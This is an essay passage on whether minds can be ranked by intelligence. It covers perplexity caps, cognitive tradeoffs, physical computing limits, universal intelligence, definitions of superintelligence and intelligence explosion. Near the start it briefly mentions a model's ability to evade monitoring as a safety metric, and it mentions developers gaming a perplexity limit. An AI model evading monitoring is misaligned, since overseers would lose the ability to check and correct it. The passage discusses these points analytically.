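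Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model is far more capable. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as the best scores for downloadable models, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

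Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number through how they train and test a model, without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it might stay within a limit on perplexity while still being dangerous. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do some good as part of a larger set of rules.

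Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Anthropic wants to track several things instead, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Two models with the same overall capability could differ greatly on the other two measures, and those differences may matter more for safety.

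## Which tradeoffs more resources remove

Two AI models can tie on an index and still have different strengths, and a larger budget would usually improve both of them. Whether it would also stop their abilities from competing depends on the conflict. The seven alleged conflicts give different answers to the three questions from the start:

| Conflict | Can a mind choose a new balance for each task? | Does a larger budget move the frontier outward? | Does the conflict remain at every finite budget? |
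| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed and accuracy | Yes, by waiting for more or less evidence | Yes, unless evidence arrives at a fixed rate | Yes, wherever the evidence is noisy |
| Exploring and exploiting | Yes, but it can't recover lost reward | Only if the budget buys rounds, copies or information | Yes, if choosing an option is the only way to learn about it |
| Creativity and reliability | Yes, by generating freely and then checking | Yes, especially with a good verifier | Not where checking is exact and cheap |
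| Doing well on every possible problem | Only with evidence about the kind of problem | Not on average over all problems | Yes |
| Many tasks in one network | Yes, by routing | Yes, with more parameters | Not if the list of tasks is finite and the network can tell them apart |
| Learning quickly and doing several things at once | Partly, by taking turns or practicing | Yes, with more hardware | Yes, if enough tasks arrive at once |
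| Skills in one human brain | Hardly, since training takes years | Probably, but nobody can add capacity to test it | Unknown |

Whether more resources remove a tradeoff depends mostly on what is in short supply. If a neural network has too few parameters for all its tasks, a developer can add more until every task has enough. The taxi drivers may face a similar shortage, if their hippocampus runs out of room for new associations.

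When time is short, more resources help but don't remove the tradeoff between speed and accuracy. In the drift-diffusion model, cutting errors from 1.8% to 0.25% takes about 55% more time at any drift rate (the average speed at which evidence accumulates). A mind with better evidence has a higher drift rate, so the same 55% adds much less time.

Computing power helps least when the mind lacks information about the world. A player who knows nothing about two slot machines has to try them to learn which pays more, and a mind can't predict the next problem by thinking longer if the problems arrive in no pattern.

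### Conflicts of the same kind

Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, sort such tradeoffs by four properties of any system with a function. Performance is how well the system produces the intended result, and efficiency is how little time, energy and machinery it needs. Robustness is how well it copes with noise and damage. Flexibility is how wide a range of inputs it can handle.

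They class the tradeoffs between speed and accuracy and between exploring and exploiting as tradeoffs between efficiency and performance, because in each case a mind gets better results by taking more time. They use the London taxi drivers, along with animals that specialize in one kind of food, as examples of the tradeoff between performance and flexibility. The no free lunch theorems and negative transfer seem to belong there too, since both concern what a system loses by handling a wider range of problems.

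The tradeoff between creativity and reliability isn't on their list, but it resembles their conflict between flexibility and robustness. They imagine two military systems that identify aircraft from pictures. One matches every picture to a model it already has, while the other can add new models, so it has to decide whether an odd picture shows a secret aircraft or a familiar one from a strange angle. A mind that considers unusual ideas has the same problem. The list also leaves out the tradeoff between learning quickly and doing several things at once, which is a choice between saving practice time now and saving working time later.

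A system can often ease a conflict between two properties by giving up some of a third. Complex statistical models tend to fit the noise in their data, so their predictions vary from one sample to the next, while simple models vary less but make systematic errors. Averaging many complex models removes much of the variation without adding systematic errors, but it takes more computation than running one. A mind with ample resources can tolerate this kind of inefficiency. Del Giudice and Crespi add that a third resource may either improve both properties without changing the shape of their conflict or make the conflict itself milder. For most of their examples, there is too little evidence to tell which happens.

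Some conflicts don't ease this way. If an engineer makes a thermostat respond more strongly to slow changes in temperature, it will amplify fast ones, such as those from another heater that switches on and off every few minutes. In the mathematics of feedback control, the loss on fast changes exactly equals the gain on slow ones. The engineer can only choose which changes the thermostat handles badly, unless the thermostat gets new information, such as the other heater's timetable.

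The framework covers single systems with one fairly clear function. Del Giudice and Crespi say it doesn't directly apply when two abilities with different purposes compete, as some researchers think understanding machines and understanding people do. Kelly and Hoel mostly have this kind of conflict in mind, so the framework can't show how common such conflicts are.

### Many specialists in one mind

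With enough resources, a mind might not have to choose between specialists. It could store one for each task, run several at once and change its settings whenever the task changes. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* describes physically possible minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, copy themselves and trade experiences. Even brains have more than one specialist for some jobs. Mammals, for example, have a fast but inaccurate circuit for detecting predators and a slower, more accurate one.

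Kaura puts the most emphasis on this possibility, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a post from soon after Hoel's July 2017 essay. If a good memory interferes with creativity, a person can't temporarily turn memory down, but an artificial mind might be able to. Kaura argues that better self-management of this kind could make many tradeoffs temporary, which human ones never could be. A reader of Hoel's essay, *superintelligence is a free lunch*, made a similar point, that software can temporarily change its architecture to be good at whatever it needs to do.

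Kaura is right about anything that works like a setting. A language model's temperature, reasoning budget and number of attempts can all change from one question to the next. But people can also switch between speed and accuracy from one trial to the next, so the difference between people and machines is smaller here than Kaura suggests.

Training is harder to reverse. After reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, raising the model's sampling temperature didn't restore it. A developer could keep the old version and use whichever suited the problem, but storing both takes twice the memory. Switching also can't recover the reward a player has already lost by exploring.

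Self-management makes a tradeoff temporary when the mind can reassign the scarce resource, as it can with processor time, and the tasks come one after another. It doesn't help when one task needs both abilities at the same moment. For example, a pilot whose engine fails needs a decision that is both quick and right.

### Choosing and combining

A mind with many specialists also has to pick the right one for each task. Suppose the right specialist succeeds 95% of the time and a wrong one 50%, while a single generalist would succeed 90% of the time on everything. The specialists do better overall only if the mind picks correctly more than 89% of the time. The language models that got easy questions wrong by reasoning too long had a problem of this kind, since they were able to answer briefly but didn't stop when they should have.

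Del Giudice and Crespi describe mathematical models in which even the best possible design has subsystems that systematically conflict, because computing resources are limited. They also discuss simple rules of thumb, such as choosing a restaurant by price alone, which can be more accurate than methods that use all the available information. Each rule suits a particular kind of environment, so the difficult part becomes choosing the rule.

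Later work found that statistical models that keep all the information, but heavily discount some of it, can beat these rules of thumb. The extra information did no harm once the model gave it the right weight, though the calculation took longer. So the rules don't show that extra resources can make a mind worse.

Combining results also takes time. Suppose a job takes one copy of a mind 10,000 seconds and divides evenly among n copies, but one of them then has to add up the results at a second each. The total is 10,000/n + n seconds:

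| Copies | Working | Combining | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

Past 100 copies, each new one slows the job down. If combining took a hundredth of a second per copy, 1,000 copies would finish in 20 seconds. Merging in rounds could be just as fast. If pairs of copies merge their results at the same time, and then pairs of pairs do the same, 1,024 copies need only ten rounds of one second each. But past about 8,000 copies, another round takes more time than it saves, and many jobs don't divide evenly.

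Kaura expects machines to be much better at this than people. A human group combines what its members know through vague language, and every member must learn many of the same things separately. The parts of an artificial mind could exchange information more directly and duplicate less learning. This is a plausible reply to the claim by Kelly and Hoel that integration makes general minds require too many resources, but Kaura gives no measurements. A commenter on the post objected that a mind made of many specialized parts will have more bottlenecks, so adding hardware may improve it less.

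Finally, a thousand specialists that share nothing need a thousand times the memory of one and a thousand rounds of training. Sharing reduces these requirements. One language model, for example, needed only 1.4 times the parameters to handle four times as many languages. But computation that a developer uses to train one skill still isn't available for another.

### Signal delay

Signals also take longer to travel between the parts of a larger computer. Light crosses 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, about the time a one-gigahertz processor takes per step. If every part needs the latest results from every other part before each step, no two parts can be more than 30 centimeters apart. The limit is 15 centimeters if a part has to request those results and wait for the answer.

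*The physics of information processing superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) examines what such limits mean for enormous computers. In one planet-sized design, the links between processors fill more than 99.9% of the volume, although only 1% of them are long-range. A later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, calculates that a signal takes 0.04 seconds to cross a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometers, so the whole machine could synchronize only 25 times a second. By comparison, human neurons can fire up to about 100 times a second.

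Very large minds can still exist, but they have to work as a hierarchy, with small groups of processors that run fast and exchange results with distant groups more slowly. Even a small computer would need to work this way if it were fast enough. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* considers a one-kilogram, one-liter machine that is as fast as physics allows. Each of its bits could flip about ten billion times in the time a signal took to cross the machine, so it would have to do most of its work in parallel.

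Heat creates a similar conflict between how much thought a computer can do and how fast and unified that thought is. Sandberg's post describes a computer that uses very efficient hardware, runs as hot as its materials can withstand and cools only by radiation. At full speed, its radius can be at most 470 meters. At 3% of full speed, each part gives off a thousandth of the heat, so the radius can be 470 kilometers. The larger computer does about 30 million times as much computation in total, but signals take three milliseconds to cross it instead of three microseconds.

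*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) says that the speed of light limits how much computing power can contribute to a decision in a given time, whether it belongs to one agent or to several that communicate. With a nanosecond to respond, a processor can use only hardware within 15 centimeters, a sphere of about 14 liters. With ten nanoseconds, it can use hardware in a thousand times that volume. With a tenth of a second, roughly the response time of a human brain, the radius is 15,000 kilometers, more than the diameter of the Earth. More resources don't remove this limit for any mind, but it wouldn't stop a machine from using computers all over the planet to answer as fast as a person.

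### Energy, speed and accuracy in bacteria

Physical laws may also require a system to use more energy to be more accurate. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by sensing changes in the concentration of chemicals around it. When the concentration jumps, the activity of its receptors changes in less than a second, then returns almost to its old level over about a minute. This recovery, called adaptation, keeps the receptors sensitive to the next change. The cell adapts by adding small chemical marks to each receptor or removing them, which uses energy.

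In 2012 Ganhui Lan and colleagues proposed a relation between the power this takes, the speed ω of adaptation and the error ε, which is how far the activity ends up from its proper level:

power = k × ω × ln(ε₀/ε)

Here k and ε₀ are constants. Adapting twice as fast at the same accuracy takes twice the power, and so does cutting the error from ε₀/10 to ε₀/100 at the same speed. With ten times the power, a cell could adapt ten times as fast at the same accuracy, but at any fixed power it would still have to trade speed against accuracy. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017) summarizes the result by saying that adaptation can be both fast and accurate only if it uses a lot of energy. In measurements consistent with this, starving bacteria adapted more slowly as their energy ran down but stayed just as accurate.

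In *Energy dissipation in an adaptive molecular circuit*, Wang, Lan and Tang (2015) analyzed the same model mathematically and found that the error also depends on how many marks a receptor can hold, which the formula leaves out. An *E. coli* receptor in the model can hold four, and with the values Wang and colleagues used, its error can't fall much below 2% however much energy the cell uses. With eight marks, the limit would be about one in ten million, and the energy use would hardly change. They conclude that there is no minimum energy for a given accuracy.

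Adding a little memory can therefore improve accuracy when adding much more energy can't. The tradeoff with speed is harder to avoid because, in the model's equations, the recovery rate approaches zero as energy use does. A receptor with many marks could therefore be accurate on very little power, but it would recover slowly.

### The same frontier a thousandfold apart

A tradeoff can remain however many resources a mind has and still matter little when comparing two minds. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a person's also has to think longer to be more accurate, but it does a year's worth of human thinking in under nine hours. The online essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this point about computational complexity theory, which describes how quickly the work grows as problems get larger. The work may grow at the same rate for people and machines, but the theory, by design, leaves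 out how fast each of them works.

Chess is a good example because both people and programs find better moves with more time. The essay compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, 2882, with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The rating formula predicts that Komodo would take 94% of the points against Carlsen. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

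How much a thousandfold advantage in resources helps depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows in proportion to size, a mind with a thousand times the resources can solve problems a thousand times as large. If it grows with the square of the size, that mind can solve problems only about 32 times as large. If the work doubles with each added item, it can handle only about ten more items.

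That last case would seriously limit any mind, however many resources it had, but it often applies only to perfect answers. Finding the shortest route through many cities can take an enormous amount of computation. But according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

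## What ranking of minds is left, and what superintelligence needs

A mind that finds better chess moves and shorter routes than any person could still be worse than people at something else. Whether it then counts as more intelligent depends on how we turn profiles into a ranking. Dominance, the center fielder's advantage over an amateur, requires no decision about which abilities matter most, but it leaves many pairs unranked. A weighted sum ranks every pair, but the order can depend on the weights:

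| Mind | Memory | Planning | Equal weights | 40% memory, 60% planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 | 1 | 13 | 10.6 |
| B | 9 | 16 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 25 | 24 |

A beats B only if memory gets more than about 48% of the weight. C dominates both, so it ranks above them under any positive weights. In general, one mind dominates another exactly when it scores higher under every choice of positive weights, so dominance leaves pairs like A and B unranked.

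### Every computable environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a weighted sum that covers every task a computer could set. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. Their measure is:

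universal intelligence = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × V

V, which is at most 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a K of 20 counts about a thousandth as much as one with a K of 10. Program length depends on the computer that runs the program, so Legg and Hutter also have to choose a reference machine.

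The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in most simple ones. A basic learner that records which actions have brought rewards after each observation scores higher. One that also remembers the previous step scores higher still, because it can learn, for example, that alternating between two buttons brings a reward. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI or calculate any agent's score exactly.

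Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

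Dominance has no weights to dispute, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it ranks no agent above another if we count every computable environment. Suppose one agent always presses the left button, and a much cleverer one starts by pressing the right. Some computable environment gives full reward forever if the first press is left, and no reward ever again if it is right. The clever agent does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the simple one.

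The same trick works for any two agents that behave differently. If they first differ on the hundredth move, the environment can reproduce the observations leading up to that move and then punish one agent's choice. So every policy (rule for choosing actions) is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to policies that choose at random. Unlike the no free lunch theorems, this result doesn't depend on giving all problems equal weight. It also holds for much smaller collections of environments, provided they include these punishing ones.

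Leike and Hutter found that the weighted sum is also flawed, because the score depends heavily on the reference machine. They describe weights that give 99.9% of the total to a single environment, where the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward forever or none. An agent scores above 0.999 if it starts with the right action and below 0.001 if it doesn't, whatever else it can do. With a suitable reference machine, AIXI scores close to zero, and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

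Changing the reference machine makes little difference to K, as Legg and Hutter argued, because it adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. But even a few bits can change the weights a lot. Adding ten bits to the description of every ordinary environment divides its weight by 1,024, which leaves about 99.9% of the total weight for the punishing one.

Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the method does not produce stable ratings. Without a definition of a natural machine, universal intelligence does not give one objective ranking of minds. It still usefully describes what a ranking would involve. It fails partly because it covers such a wide range of environments, including ones few people care about,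 such as those that punish a harmless first move forever.

### Arbitrary weights and uneven steps

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that any single number used to measure it would be arbitrary. To get a number, you would have to divide all thinking into types of task, score a mind on each type, and choose a formula to combine the scores. They argue that if one reasonable model put a system's intelligence at 3.56, another about equally reasonable model would give a very different result.

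Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to treating human strengths as the standard. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and would fail at nearly all their goals in the deep sea. Yet they accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. So they allow that some comparisons give the same result under all reasonable weightings of abilities, even though no particular weighting is correct.

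Gregory Lewis raises a different problem in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Even a scale for one ability may lack equal steps, whereas each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. One popular scale rates an AI model by how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 reached 719. In minutes, this update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. In doublings, it was an advance of about 1.3, compared with more than eight between one minute and 293.

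Lewis thinks neither version is the true scale of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness, since the size of its steps depends on the S-shaped curve Epoch assumes. Lewis still expects a model with a higher score to be better in most cases, and thinks we can sometimes tell which of two gaps is larger. Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem, until physicists developed a theory they could use to judge which thermometers to trust.

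Uneven steps are a serious problem for weighted sums but not for dominance. In the table above, A beats B by 13 to 12.5 with equal weights. If we replace each score by its square root, A has 5 for memory and 1 for planning, B has 3 and 4, and B wins by 3.5 to 3, though the minds themselves are the same. C still dominates both, because dominance depends only on which mind is better at each ability, not by how much.

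### Restricting the tasks

We can avoid much of the disagreement about weights by comparing minds on a limited set of tasks. Suppose one mind leads another by 30 points on nine tasks and trails it by 10 on the tenth. The first mind ranks higher as long as the tenth task gets less than 75% of the weight, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree about the order. If each mind led on five of the ten tasks by similar amounts, the order would depend on the weights.

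According to Lewis, a single axis works fairly well within some groups because similar minds tend to have similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. Human brains resemble each other, and so do language models, but an axis drawn for one group fits the other poorly. Lewis jokes that a bat scientist would note that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious sonar.

Choosing the tasks also sets the weights, since every task left out gets a weight of zero. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that a list of human tasks is biased towards humans, but that bias is harmless if the question is whether machines will outdo people at science, persuasion or running companies.

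### What superintelligence requires

The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 2014, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

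Both definitions compare a machine with one reference point, the best that humans can do in each field. Good's version is demanding, because the machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. This is roughly dominance over a profile that no single human has. The profile is fixed, so comparing a machine with it doesn't require a scale that ranks all minds. "Far" and "greatly" require some idea of distance, but we can judge that separately in each field, for instance by how often the machine wins at chess.

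Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires exceeding humans in "virtually all" domains, so it allows exceptions. Some are unavoidable, since people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly and no machine can be better at it. But the definition gives a clear answer only when the exceptions are minor. If a machine exceeded humans at everything except planning, people might reasonably disagree about whether it was superintelligent, depending on how much weight they gave planning.

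Kelly and Hoel's argument doesn't rule out superintelligence. In a reply for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten pointed out that all of Kelly's claims could be true and a machine could still outperform us. He doubted, though, that machines would overtake people at a single moment. If intelligence has many dimensions, they will pass us in one dimension after another.

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parody the argument in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which gives seven mock proofs that no machine can be larger than a human. One holds that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and any machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. They allow in a footnote that lamp posts exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

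The parody works because a cargo ship is larger than a person by every measure anyone cares about. Size also involves tradeoffs, since an engineer with a fixed amount of steel can make a tower taller only by making it thinner. A skyscraper is still both taller and wider than a person. The parody shows that a comparison can be meaningful even when it involves many measures, but it can't show that mental abilities are like height and weight, which are few and easy to list.

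AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the parody to defend worries about AI, but concedes that adult humans aren't better than chimpanzees at everything. The post argues that this doesn't help the chimpanzees, which survive because humans let them. If so, a machine could be dangerous without meeting Good's definition, provided it had a large enough lead in the abilities that give control over the world. A reader replied that even very capable systems will keep some weaknesses that look absurd to us, and will run into them when they attempt something really big. The reader thinks this makes the danger stranger but doesn't remove it.

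### One capacity that improves itself

Good also set out the argument for an intelligence explosion, which seems to need a single scale because each machine has to be more intelligent than the last. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers first assumes such a scale, then restates the argument without it.

The new version depends on two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more. Chalmers suggests programming ability. H is a capacity we care about, such as some kind of reasoning, that rises whenever G rises far enough. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, and nothing stops the process, G will grow enormously and H will grow with it. If each generation of machines is 10% better at programming than the last, after 49 generations they will be more than 100 times better than at the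 start.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle to finding such a capacity. If successive gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. The link between G and H could also fail because of tradeoffs between abilities. Suppose humans score 10 on both programming and social reasoning, and the first machine scores 20 on both. Each later machine doubles the previous one's programming score but loses two points of social reasoning. The seventh machine scores 1,280 on programming and only 8 on social reasoning, so it no longer dominates humans.

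Chalmers answers that G need not come with H in the same machine, as long as better programmers are better at creating systems with H. The seventh machine could build a separate specialist in social reasoning and consult it when necessary. A tradeoff within one design would stop the explosion from reaching H only if it also prevented the machines from building and using such specialists.

### Growth without bound and minds beyond ours

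Tradeoffs are a bigger problem for claims about how much more intelligent than us a machine could become. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad describes the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". Such a claim needs a scale on which one mind can have ten times as much intelligence as another.

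Suppose a machine's score on one ability rises from 50 to 5,000 while its score on another falls from 50 to 40. The machine is now about 50 times as intelligent as before if the two abilities have equal weight, but slightly less intelligent if the second has 99.9% of the weight. Even without a tradeoff, whether growth is unbounded can depend on the scale. If a score G starts at 100 and rises by 10% per generation, it grows forever, while G/(G + 100) starts at 0.5 and never reaches 1, even though both scales put the machines in the same order. Chalmers recognizes this problem and says the argument is interesting only on a measure that fits our intuitive judgments of intelligence.

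Minds that all exceed ours may also be hard to rank against one another. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes three forms superintelligence could take. One does what a human mind does, but much faster. Another consists of many smaller minds working together, and is especially good at jobs that divide into parts. The third can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, without necessarily being faster. All three could exceed humans in nearly every field without any of them dominating another.

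Ranking minds by which does better on "virtually all" tasks, to borrow Bostrom's phrase, would not settle the order either. Suppose there are ten machines and ten tasks. The first machine scores 11 on the first task, 12 on the second and so on up to 20. Each later machine scores one point more than the one before it on every task, except that a score of 20 drops to 11. Each later machine therefore beats the one before it on nine of the ten tasks, and the first machine also beats the last on nine. The ranking is circular, so none of the ten is the most intelligent. But if people score 10 on every task, all ten machines outscore them on every task.
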